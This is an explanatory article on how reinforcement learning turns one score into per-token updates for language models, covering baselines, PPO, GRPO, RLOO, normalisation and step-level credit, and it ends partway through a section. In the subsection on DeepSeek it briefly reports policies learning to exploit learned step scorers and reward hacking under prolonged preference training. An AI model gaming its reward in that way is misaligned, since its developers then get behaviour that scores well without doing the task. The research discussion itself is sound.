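# Reward shaping, normalisation and step-level credit in reinforcement learning for language models

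## How one score trains every token

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the results of its actions and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a model has learned to predict text. They first used it to fit models to human preferences, with a second network, the reward model, scoring outputs in place of human judges. They later extended it to mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the final answer, and to agents, which are models that work through a task by calling tools and reading the results.

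Most reinforcement learning for language models scores each output with a single number. An output may contain thousands of tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes), and the algorithm has to convert that number into an adjustment for each one. Before the algorithm uses the number to update the model's weights, reward shaping transforms it or adds terms to it, normalisation rescales it against other scores, and step-level credit gives different parts of the output different numbers. Whether these methods help depends on what the algorithm already does without them.

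### Writing as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the text so far, and a sampler draws one. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state $s_t$, the next token is the action $a_t$, and the model is the policy $\pi_\theta$, a rule that gives each possible action a probability, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. A complete output, from the prompt to the final answer, is an attempt, also called a rollout or trajectory.

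*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual formulation, in which only the end-of-text token receives a score from the reward model. Every other token receives at most a small penalty for drifting from the model's starting point. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Many recent runs omit the penalty, including those in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) and *AgentMath* (2025), two papers on models that use tools to do mathematics. The only reward is then the one for the finished attempt.

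The return at a given point is the sum of the rewards from there to the end. When the only reward comes at the very end, the return is the same number $R$ at every token. In games and robotics, algorithms usually discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ below 1, but language-model training almost always sets $\gamma$ to 1. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the score applies to the whole answer, so discounting would shrink early tokens' contribution for no good reason.

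### From the score to a gradient

Training should raise the average score, $J(\theta)$. The obstacle is that nobody can differentiate a score. An answer checker returns 0 or 1, and that verdict has no slope with respect to the model's weights. The probability of producing a given attempt does have a slope, though, and the derivation works on that instead. Write $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability of attempt $\tau$ and $R(\tau)$ for its score:

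$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)$$

The second step uses the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$. It matters because the right-hand side is now an average over attempts that the model itself produces, so a handful of sampled attempts gives an estimate of it. The probability of an attempt is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Whatever the outside world contributes (the prompt, a tool's reply) does not depend on $\theta$ and drops out. What remains is the policy gradient:

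$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

For each token the model wrote, the algorithm finds the direction in weight space that would make the token more likely in its context, multiplies that direction by the score, and moves the weights by the result. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, does little more than this. It uses the same score for every token, which is called uniform credit.

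Giving every token the same credit produces a gradient estimate that is correct on average, even though some tokens matter more than others. If the choice between two wordings makes no difference to the result, both appear in good and bad attempts at the same rates, and over enough attempts the updates to their probabilities cancel. The estimate is noisy because the cancellation is incomplete in any one batch. Irrelevant tokens therefore become more or less likely depending on which attempts they happened to be in.

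Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, point out that this noise grows with the length of the task, because the effect of each action gets mixed up with the effects of everything before and after it. They consider bias, an error that persists on average, worse than high variance (noise). High variance means that training needs more samples, whereas bias can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited samples. The plain policy gradient has high variance but no bias, and many methods for reducing the variance introduce some bias.

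### Subtracting a baseline

One remedy that adds no bias is to subtract a reference value, called the baseline, from each score. Suppose four attempts earn 101, 101, 100 and 100. The plain formula pushes the probability of all four up sharply, and only slightly more for the two better ones. Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 leaves +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

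The subtraction changes nothing on average, for a reason that takes one line. For any baseline $b(s)$ that depends on the state,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Subtracting a baseline from the score therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the token being scored. It can use the prompt and all the earlier text, but not the token itself or anything that follows from it.

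The score minus the baseline estimates the advantage, which is how much better the action did than expected from that state. Its sign determines whether a token becomes more or less likely, and its size determines by how much. The average score is the obvious baseline, though it isn't quite the best constant one. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reproduces Weaver and Tao's proof that variance is lowest when the baseline is an average that weights each attempt's score by the squared size of its gradient. This weighting is rarely used in practice. The common methods differ in how they obtain the expected score.

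### PPO: a second network predicts the score

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, trains a second network beside the policy. This critic reads a partial attempt and predicts the return, a prediction written $V(s_t)$. PPO usually turns the critic's predictions into advantages by the method that Schulman and colleagues introduced, generalised advantage estimation:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

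Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, and $\delta_t$ is the surprise, or how much the expected total reward rose or fell when the model wrote that token. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later surprises.

In an invented example, a critic puts the chance of success at 0.5 at the start of a problem, 0.8 after a good first step and 0.2 after an arithmetic slip. The attempt fails after one more step. With $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=0$, the three steps receive +0.3, −0.6 and −0.2, which rewards the good step and penalises the slip most. With $\lambda=1$, they receive −0.5, −0.8 and −0.2, which is the final score of 0 minus the critic's prediction before each step. The $\lambda=0$ values look much more sensible, but they depend entirely on the critic being right. The $\lambda=1$ values are noisier but stay correct on average even if the critic is poor.

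The textbook gives 0.95 as a common value of $\lambda$ for language models. At this value, a temporal-difference error three tokens later has a weight of $0.95^3$, about 0.86, but one 100 tokens later has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, about 0.006. In a long answer, the final score therefore has almost no direct effect on the updates for early tokens, which depend almost entirely on nearby changes in the critic's predictions.

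PPO's other component limits the size of updates. The algorithm may take several gradient steps on one batch of attempts, and after the first step the policy no longer matches the one that wrote them. PPO therefore multiplies each advantage by the ratio $\rho_t$ of the token's new probability to its old one, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

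Clipping discourages large changes in token probabilities but does not assign credit among tokens. Once a token with a positive advantage becomes more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as before, its gradient falls to zero. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once it becomes less than $1-\varepsilon$ times as likely. With a single gradient step per batch, the ratio of new to old probability is 1 for every token, so clipping has no effect.

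The critic takes a lot of memory and compute because it is typically about as large as the policy. PPO can need four models in memory at once: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a frozen copy of the starting policy for the KL penalty. The critic is also hard to train, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's paper introducing GRPO, observes that scoring only the last token makes it difficult to learn accurate predictions at every token.

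Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether the critic's smoothing was useful. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on a dataset of human preferences with four values of $\lambda$, and the reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ went from 1 towards 0, so the least biased setting did best. Across several models and datasets, a REINFORCE-style method beat PPO by between 3.2% and 20.3% in win rate. They argue that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each point, so its gradients are much less noisy than those of a robot controller that starts from random weights. The result is good evidence that a critic is unnecessary for the preference tasks they tested, such as summarisation and dialogue, but weaker evidence about attempts that run to tens of thousands of tokens.

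### RLOO and GRPO: the other attempts set the standard

Without a critic, the algorithm can still find out what to expect on a given prompt by trying it several times. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO, samples $k$ attempts and judges each against the average of the others:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

Leaving the attempt's own score out of its baseline satisfies the independence condition exactly, so the estimate stays unbiased. The price is more sampling.

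Group Relative Policy Optimization, GRPO, also samples a group of attempts at one task. It subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation, a step known as group normalisation:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

It uses this number in PPO's clipped objective for every token of attempt $i$. The mean here includes the attempt's own score. This does little harm, though it appears to breach the independence condition, because the textbook shows that the mean-subtracted score equals the RLOO advantage times $(G-1)/G$, a constant that the learning rate absorbs. The main difference between the two methods is the division.

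GRPO removes the critic but can still use a reward model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a method that needs no reward model, which is true of runs in which a program checks the answers, but DeepSeekMath's own run scored outputs with a learned reward model. That run used a pool of about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 outputs for each. It raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. These figures compare the model before and after training, so they show that GRPO works but not that it beats PPO. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls GRPO the de facto standard for training language models to reason.

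Four attempts at one problem, each scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, are enough to show how these methods behave.

| Scores | Score minus group mean | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.50, +0.50, −0.50, −0.50 | +0.67, +0.67, −0.67, −0.67 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.75, then −0.25 three times | +1, then −0.33 three times | +1.73, then −0.58 three times |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | all 0 | all 0 | all 0 |

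In the second row, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}$, or 0.433, so the success gets $0.75/0.433=1.73$ and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433=-0.58$. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, PyTorch's default, gives +1.5 and −0.5.) If the successful attempt is 2,000 tokens long, every token gets +1.73, including those in any false start that the model later corrected. If a failed attempt has nine sound steps and a slip at the end, the tokens in all ten steps get −0.58.

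Dividing by the standard deviation also gives a group with lopsided rewards a larger multiplier than one with evenly split rewards (2.31 against 2 in this example). Researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw. For a single question, the division changes the size of the update but not its direction.

The third row is an all-fail group. Every score equals the mean, so the numerator of every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator (0.0001 in the textbook's code) to get 0 instead of an error. The policy learns nothing from the computing time spent on these attempts, and the same is true when all four succeed. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps a group only when at least one attempt succeeds and at least one fails.

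Larger groups also help, unless the model never solves a problem. If it solves the problem 5% of the time, the chance that every attempt fails is 81% in a group of four but only about 4% in a group of 64.

### What earns a reward, and how long an attempt is

All the scores so far have been outcome rewards, given once for the final result. A process reward scores a step or turn within the attempt, and usually comes from a separate model that judges steps. GRPO can use either kind. DeepSeekMath's version for process rewards pools the step scores of the whole group, normalises them with the pooled mean and standard deviation, and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. In a five-step attempt, a token in step three gets the sum for steps three, four and five. Tokens in the same attempt can therefore get different values, and the quality of those values depends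 on how well the steps are judged.

The distinction between a step and a turn matters once a model uses tools. A step is a unit of reasoning inside an output, while a turn is one action by the model followed by a reply from a tool or another part of its environment. For a single answer, the next state is always the old text plus the new token. For an agent, it also includes replies such as a web page, a test result or an error message. The same action may bring a different reply another time, and part of the environment's state may never appear in the text. AgentMath still applies the unchanged GRPO formula to such attempts, giving the whole sequence of reasoning and tool calls one score and one advantage.

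Attempts have become much longer since that formula appeared. In the original GRPO run, DeepSeekMath capped outputs at 1,024 tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment (deciding how much each part of an attempt contributed to the result), reports that a school-level problem takes about 500 tokens and a hard competition problem takes from 10,000 to more than 30,000. DeepSeek's R1 model averages about 23,000 on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. Agents commonly run for 10 to 100 turns or more and use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. In one set-up on SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs, they averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, which is 128 times the DeepSeekMath cap. Each attempt still receives only one score, at the end.

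### Where a designer can intervene

There are four places to change the number between the score and the update, and they do different things to the goal of training.

The designer can cap the score, compress its range, or lower it for overly long answers. In a typical case described in the textbook, reward models give unpredictable scores to answers cut off at the length limit, so developers score only finished answers and assign the rest a fixed penalty. Any such change redefines success, and training will push the policy toward the new definition wherever it differs from the old one.

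When normalising scores, subtracting the mean is safe by the baseline argument, but that argument doesn't cover dividing by the standard deviation, which changes how much each question counts. GRPO also divides by the length of each attempt, because it averages over the attempt's tokens. If a failed attempt of 1,000 tokens and one of 10,000 both have a normalised score of −0.58, each token in the longer one gets a tenth of the weight. DAPO instead averages over all the tokens in the group, which gives every token the same weight and long attempts more influence.

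The third option is to add a term to the score, such as the KL penalty or a bonus for a good step or a well-formed tool call. An added term normally gives the policy something else to maximise, whether or not it leads to correct answers. The known exception assigns each state a number, called a potential $\Phi(s)$, and adds only the change in potential, $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$. Over an attempt, these terms cancel except at the ends, and Schulman and colleagues show that they do not change the true advantage of any action. Their own estimator is related to this scheme, with the critic's prediction as the potential and $\lambda$ as an extra discount.

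Finally, the designer can reduce noise by dividing the result among the tokens, steps or turns, so that a mistake at turn 3 no longer gets the same credit as the good work around it. PPO's critic does this, and other methods try to do it without a critic. The division doesn't change the objective as long as each share is correct on average, up to a baseline. If the shares are consistently wrong in one direction, they introduce bias that more samples won't remove.

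## What goes wrong when one number covers many steps

People may object to training on a single score for any of three reasons. The first is that the reward comes late, as when a coding agent works for two hours before a test suite passes or fails. The delay slows training, but it doesn't weaken the reward, because without discounting an early step gets as much of it as the last one. The second is that the estimator spreads the reward evenly across steps. This depends on the algorithm, since PPO uses a critic to spread the same late reward unevenly. The third is that the score combines several goals. If a designer sums correctness, brevity and formatting, a correct but rambling answer can tie with a wrong but tidy one, and dividing the total among steps won't show which goal the attempt met.

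Even spreading is the hardest of these to pin down, because on average it does nothing wrong.

### Right on average, wrong in single attempts

*VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that uniform credit is approximately right on average in GRPO too, if we ignore clipping, the correction for old samples and the division by length.

Individual attempts can give the same step opposite credit. If two attempts begin with the same sound step, word for word, and only one succeeds, subtracting the mean gives them advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. The algorithm then pushes the step up and down by the same amount, so its probability doesn't change. This makes some sense, because both attempts contain the step and neither shows what happens without it.

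A real comparison needs some attempts that took the step and some that didn't. Take $G$ attempts that agree up to a certain point, after which $m$ of them take a particular step. Adding up the advantages of those $m$ attempts gives the net push on the step:

$$\sum_{i\in\text{with}}(R_i-\bar R)=\frac{m(G-m)}{G}\,\big(\bar R_{\text{with}}-\bar R_{\text{without}}\big)$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average score of the whole group, and the two terms on the right are the average scores with and without the step. Uniform credit therefore compares these two averages, raising the step's probability if the average is higher with the step and lowering it if the average is lower. This comparison is fair, but it relies on a very small sample.

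Suppose the step raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, which is a large effect for one step in a long attempt. In a group of eight, with four attempts on each branch, the algorithm makes the better step more likely about 59% of the time and less likely about 17% of the time. In the other 23% or so, the branches tie and the step gets no push.

Seeing the difference clearly takes many more attempts. With $n$ on each branch, the standard error of the difference is

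$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4+0.4\times0.6}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.48}{n}}$$

A difference of 0.2 equals two standard errors when $n=48$ per branch, so testing one choice in one problem takes 96 attempts. Even then, the measured difference would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. If the step raised success only from 49% to 51%, the same test would need about 5,000 attempts per branch.

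No training run collects or needs evidence like this for every step. Updates push steps in the right direction more often than the wrong one, their effects add up over thousands of problems, and similar steps in different problems draw on the same weights. But attempts at the same problem rarely match word for word up to some point and then split evenly, so some methods sample new continuations from a midpoint to create this comparison.

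### Why the noise grows with length

In a short derivation, He and colleagues write an attempt's gradient as a sum with one term per token. If each term contributes about the same variance $V$, and the terms don't vary together, the gradient of an attempt of $L$ tokens has a variance of about $V\cdot L$. The second assumption is a strong one, because all the tokens share one advantage. To check the result, they had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answer one randomly chosen mathematics question 128 times, and measured how far each answer's gradient was from the average. In the last layer's attention weights, the squared distance grew roughly in proportion to the answer's length.

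Zhang argues that more total noise makes each step harder to judge, though it needn't. He estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse over 100 turns than in a single-turn task. This is a rough scaling argument, not a measurement, but a simple case shows where such a number could come from. A pass/fail score has a variance of at most 0.25, however long the attempt. If 100 independent decisions mattered equally, each would account for 1% of that variance, and detecting the effect of one would take roughly 100 times as many attempts as if it alone had settled the outcome.

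Most long attempts probably aren't like that. If three decisions settle the outcome and the other 97 are routine, those three are much easier to detect than the estimate implies. Zhang makes a similar point about mathematics, where uniform credit works reasonably well because answers contain few critical decisions for their length.

### How noise turns into bias

Sampling more attempts reduces noise but not bias. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, concludes that the methods which keep improving with scale are those with the least bias, even if they are noisy. It also notes that language-model training is very sensitive to stale data. Agents learning Atari games could train on recordings of play from almost any earlier stage, but with language models, even tiny numerical differences between the sampling and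 training software can make a run collapse. The essay conjectures that pretraining leaves the weights so finely tuned that almost any systematic push makes them worse. Whatever the cause, this sensitivity matters to anyone who wants to save compute by reusing attempts.

Reusing a batch of attempts causes bias because irrelevant pushes cancel out only if the attempts come from the current policy. After a few updates, the batch contains too many attempts that were more likely under the old policy than under the new one. An exact correction would multiply each attempt's contribution by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. That ratio is the product of the ratios for every token. If every token became just 0.1% more likely, the product over 10,000 tokens would be about 22,000, and one attempt could dominate the update. PPO and GRPO instead use each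 token's own ratio, which keeps the multipliers close to 1 but leaves part of the mismatch uncorrected.

Clipping also biases the gradient. Suppose a token that makes no difference to the result has drifted, by chance, to 1.3 times its old probability, and the clipping limit is 1.2. Clipping removes the token's upward push in successful attempts but leaves the full downward push in failed ones, so the two no longer cancel. This pulls the token back towards its old probability, which is the purpose of clipping, but the gradient is no longer an unbiased estimate of how to raise the score.

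He and colleagues find another bias in the division by length. As attempts get longer during training, GRPO's and DAPO's updates shrink. Dr. GRPO, a variant that divides by a constant, avoids this but does not reduce the noise from long attempts. The method they propose weights each attempt in inverse proportion to its length, then rescales the weights to add up to a fixed total. On CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO and this weighting reached 0.866 accuracy at step 375, whereas plain DAPO needed 1,000 steps.

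They call the method unbiased, but the proof assumes that attempts of every length have the same expected gradient. That assumption is doubtful if failed attempts tend to be longer than successful ones, because a weight that depends on length is then correlated with the result. The speed-up on their task is real even if the method is biased.

Small groups are a more complicated case. *Knapsack RL* (2025) gives the chance that a group of $N$ attempts contains both a success and a failure, and so produces any gradient at all, as

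$$1-p^N-(1-p)^N$$

where $p$ is the success rate. At a success rate of 5%, about 34% of groups of eight qualify. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the other 66% waste compute without biasing anything, because the rare successes make up for them on average. Bias comes in when the algorithm uses those few scores for something more, such as dividing by their standard deviation or throwing out uniform groups and drawing replacements. How much a question counts then depends on the size of the group as well as on the question.

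### At most one bit per attempt

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a pass/fail reward can teach. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, its result carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) shows that this has a single peak, of one bit, at a success rate of 50%. Near 0% or 100% the result is almost certain in advance, so observing it adds little.

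| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Chance that eight attempts include a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 99% |
| 25% | 0.81 | 90% |
| 12.5% | 0.54 | 66% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 34% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8% |

*bits per sample*, an essay on the same calculation, compares this with learning from a supplied answer, which yields $-\log_2 p$ bits. For a one-token answer that the model gets right 5% of the time, being shown the answer gives 4.3 bits and being told "right" or "wrong" gives 0.29. As the task gets harder, the gap widens and the updates become erratic, with long stretches of no update and then a spike. In GRPO, a single success among 64 attempts gets an advantage of +7.9.

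The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses approximate figures for GPT-4's size and training data to estimate about 3 bits of storage in the weights per token of text. At that rate, 23,000 tokens of ordinary text would correspond to about 69,000 bits, while a verdict on an attempt of the same length provides at most one bit.

If reinforcement learning adds so little information, a small number of weights should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested this with LoRA, a technique that freezes a model and trains a small add-on. One run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which provides at most 320,000 bits. The smallest add-on for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million weights, and training it worked as well as training the whole model. This result fits the argument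 but doesn't prove it, because a small add-on might also be enough if the model already had most of the skill.

Models often improve sharply within a few hundred updates, even though the reward supplies so few bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that this is possible because nearly all the information in ordinary text is irrelevant to the task, whereas every bit of the reward is about success. It cites the observation that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it gives a training signal at every token. *bits per sample* agrees that the bits are valuable but argues that they are available only once the model already succeeds fairly often. These positions are compatible, since both imply that learning from a single score is slow on hard tasks, without implying that the score is misleading.

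Dividing a one-bit reward among 10,000 tokens adds no information. A method that identifies which step deserved the credit must get that information from somewhere else, such as extra attempts, a critic trained on earlier attempts, a reference solution or a judge.

### Where long attempts go wrong

Uniform credit punishes many sound steps when a failed attempt goes wrong late. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the first mistake in failed attempts at mathematics problems. In one passage they report that it came after the 50th step in more than 60% of these attempts, and in another, over 70%. By either figure, most of the attempts contained at least 50 apparently sound steps. Earlier studies they cite found that failed attempts were on average 10,000 to 15,000 tokens longer than successful ones, so the longest attempts, where credit is noisiest,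 are disproportionately failures.

At the start of training on their own problems, every attempt failed in more than 80% of groups. They had selected most of the problems because none had been solved in 64 or 128 attempts, so the figure describes training on hard problems rather than a typical run.

To fix this, they have the model compare its failed attempt with a reference solution and rewrite the first faulty step. They then fine-tune the model on the text up to and including the correction, and run GRPO as usual. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, from 11.7% to 25.6%, but GRPO alone reached 23.5%.

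One of their controls shows that a faulty step can have an advantage close to zero. On 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row, they let it continue from just before the faulty step and, separately, from just after it. It succeeded 0.073% of the time from before the step and 0.071% from after it. Perfect credit assignment would barely have penalised these steps, because the model would nearly always have failed anyway. With the corrected step in place, the success rate rose to 1.56%, so the large advantage belonged to a correct step that the model hardly ever wrote.

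The same problem appears in web search. *ABSeeker* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had a model search backwards from the known answer to each question for the facts that a sound investigation should uncover. It then used a second prompt to score every step of 8,500 recorded searches against those facts. Each step started at 1.0, gained 0.8 for finding or confirming one of the facts, and lost 0.8 for wrongly dismissing one. Nearly 10% of the steps in failed searches scored above 1.0, and about 4% of the steps in successful searches scored below 1.0.

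In one search for a skincare brand, the agent identified the key ingredient and linked it to the right company at step 22 (a score of 1.8), discarded this evidence at step 56 (0.2), and submitted a wrong answer at step 64 (0.0). Standard GRPO would give all three steps the same negative advantage.

These shares are smaller than the InT figures might suggest, partly because merely reasonable steps scored 1.0 and only steps that contributed something specific scored higher. The shares also depend on a language model's judgement of what looks useful, and nobody measured whether each step changed the outcome. When Lu and colleagues trained on the step scores, their 4-billion-parameter model reached 37.3% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, compared with 33.5% for standard GRPO from the same starting point. The step scores drew on the known answers and on evidence gathered from the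 web, so some of the gain may come from that extra information rather than from dividing the credit more finely.

### When the record can't settle the credit

Both of these studies rely on a model's reading of a transcript, which is limited evidence of a step's credit. Zhang defines that credit as the difference in expected reward between taking the step and taking an alternative, starting from exactly the same situation and continuing in the same way afterwards. If an experimenter can restore the situation, averaging over many such pairs gives an unbiased estimate. The text, the action and the reward alone may not be enough to determine even whether the credit is positive or negative.

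The proof is a toy case with a hidden switch that is on or off with equal probability. The text looks the same either way. The agent presses button 1 whenever the switch is on and button 0 whenever it is off, and always succeeds. This could happen in at least two worlds. In one, button 1 always works and button 0 works only when the switch is off, so choosing button 1 rather than button 0 raises the average chance of success from 50% to 100%. In another, button 0 always works and button 1 works only when the switch is on, so the same choice lowers the chance from 100% to 50%. Both worlds produce identical records, so collecting more of them wouldn't distinguish one world from the other.

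The example doesn't overturn the case for uniform credit, because its agent acts on information missing from the log. In ordinary training, the model samples each token with probabilities that depend only on the text in its context. If the log contains all of that text, sampling randomises the choice as a coin toss does in a clinical trial. Hidden facts about the environment then add noise, but given that text they can't be correlated with the model's choice, as the switch is in the example.

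The problem returns when the log omits something that influenced the agent, such as a memory it consulted or a message from another agent. It also affects anyone who tries to assign credit from other people's transcripts. Zhang therefore treats scores from critics and judges as predictions until someone checks them against real reruns. Even a rerun can mislead, since feeding the old text back to the model doesn't restore a database the agent has already changed.

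## The view that the final outcome is reward enough

Finer credit requires extra information, which may be wrong. Many researchers conclude that developers should reward only the final result, which they can check, and deal with the noise by sampling more attempts. The best-known arguments for this view date from February 2024 and January 2025. By April 2026, Zhang had counted 56 core methods for assigning credit, many of them finer than one score per attempt. The early arguments reflect what their proponents had tried at the time, so they don't settle how well the newer methods work.

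### DeepSeek's case against process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists process reward models among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. General reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps. Judging whether a step is correct is difficult, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Once a model scores the steps, the policy learns to exploit it, so developers have to keep retraining the scorer. DeepSeek adds that its failures don't prove the approach can't work.

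The point about exploitation is an objection to learned reward models in general, whether they score steps or final answers. DeepSeek also chose not to use them for final answers on reasoning tasks. The objection applies much less to methods that calculate a step's credit from checked answers.

DeepSeek tested its position most directly with R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning alone. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another, equally weighted, for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required tags. Each update used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is strong evidence that outcome rewards can produce good reasoning, but it doesn't show that scoring each step would have done worse.

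The finished R1 model was trained on a wider mix of rewards. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, and used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety on general prompts. It used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

### Mistakes worth making

Moonshot AI trained its Kimi k1.5 model, also from January 2025, without a critic or a process reward model, arguing that a critic could discourage useful exploration. Suppose a half-finished solution could continue with a correct step or a mistaken one. An accurate critic rates the mistake lower, so training makes it less likely. But a model that makes the mistake, notices it and still reaches the right answer has practised the checking and backtracking that hard problems require. If only the final answer counts, training reinforces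 the whole sequence, including the recovery.

This is a good argument against judges that mark each step right or wrong, since they penalise a mistake even when the model is sure to recover. It is weaker against an accurate critic. If the model succeeds 60% of the time whether or not it makes the mistake, the critic gives no penalty. If the mistake lowers the chance of success to 50%, the critic penalises it. Outcome-only training also discourages it by the same amount on average, although it gives every step the same credit and so reinforces the mistake in attempts that recover.

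### One response, one action

Ahmadian and colleagues question whether each token should be treated as a separate action. When a model writes a single answer, each new token only extends the text, and the reward model scores only the complete text. They therefore treat the prompt as the only state and the whole response as one action. On this account, giving every token the same credit involves no approximation, because the response is a single decision.

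RLOO and REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline, which both treat the whole response as one action, beat both PPO and a plain policy gradient that treated each token as an action. The researchers concluded that modelling partial sequences is "unnecessary in the context of RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). RLOO also beat RAFT, which samples several responses and trains only on the best, so the worse responses also carried useful information.

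That conclusion applies to preference training in early 2024, where answers were short. An agent chooses its second command after seeing the reply to its first, so treating the whole attempt as one action is hard to justify. The gradient formula still holds, but the gradient estimates get noisier as attempts get longer.

### The step comparisons already inside GRPO

Uniform credit treats all tokens in an attempt alike, but several attempts can share the same opening. Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO then implicitly compares steps.

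Suppose three attempts in a group of six begin with the same tokens. Their gradient contributions at each shared token add up, which has the same effect as giving each attempt the average of the three advantages. GRPO therefore scores the opening by the average result of the attempts that contain it, as a process reward model built from sampled continuations would. If two of the three attempts continue with the same tokens after that opening, those additional shared tokens get their own score. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss averaged over all the tokens in the group.

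In their example, the three attempts with the shared opening score 1, 0 and 0, and the other three score 0.5 each. Those first three average 0.33, against 0.42 for the whole group, so the opening gets an advantage of −0.22. GRPO therefore makes the opening less likely, even though the best attempt starts with it.

Sullivan and Koller regard this as a flaw, made worse because all three attempts push in the same direction. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's loss by the number of attempts that share it. But if an opening does lead to worse results on average, the policy gradient should make it less likely, and it should weight common openings more heavily. The example does show how little evidence three attempts provide. In tests with models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, λ-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons, though many of the differences were smaller than the stated uncertainty.

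The theorem matters in practice only if attempts share a good deal of text. Sullivan and Koller found some overlap in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six attempts and in all 1,100 groups of 36, but a single shared opening token counts as overlap. If two attempts had a 99% chance of choosing the same next token at every point, they would agree for about 100 tokens on average, which is 1% of a 10,000-token solution. Once they diverge, two attempts that take the same step in different words are not directly compared.

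Overlap increased sharply as the models' validation scores levelled off, so the comparisons are richest late in training, when the policy's attempts vary least. The theorem counters the criticism that GRPO doesn't distinguish between steps, but it describes the update GRPO already makes, so it can't reduce the noise in that update.

### Signal starvation

*Explore More, Drift Less* (September 2026) extends the case to long agent tasks. Earlier researchers had found that small open models soon stopped improving when trained only on outcomes, and many responded by adding step rewards, worked examples or libraries of skills. The paper attributes the stall to how people ran the training. Its recipe, CANOPY, addresses two failures, which it calls signal starvation and policy drift.

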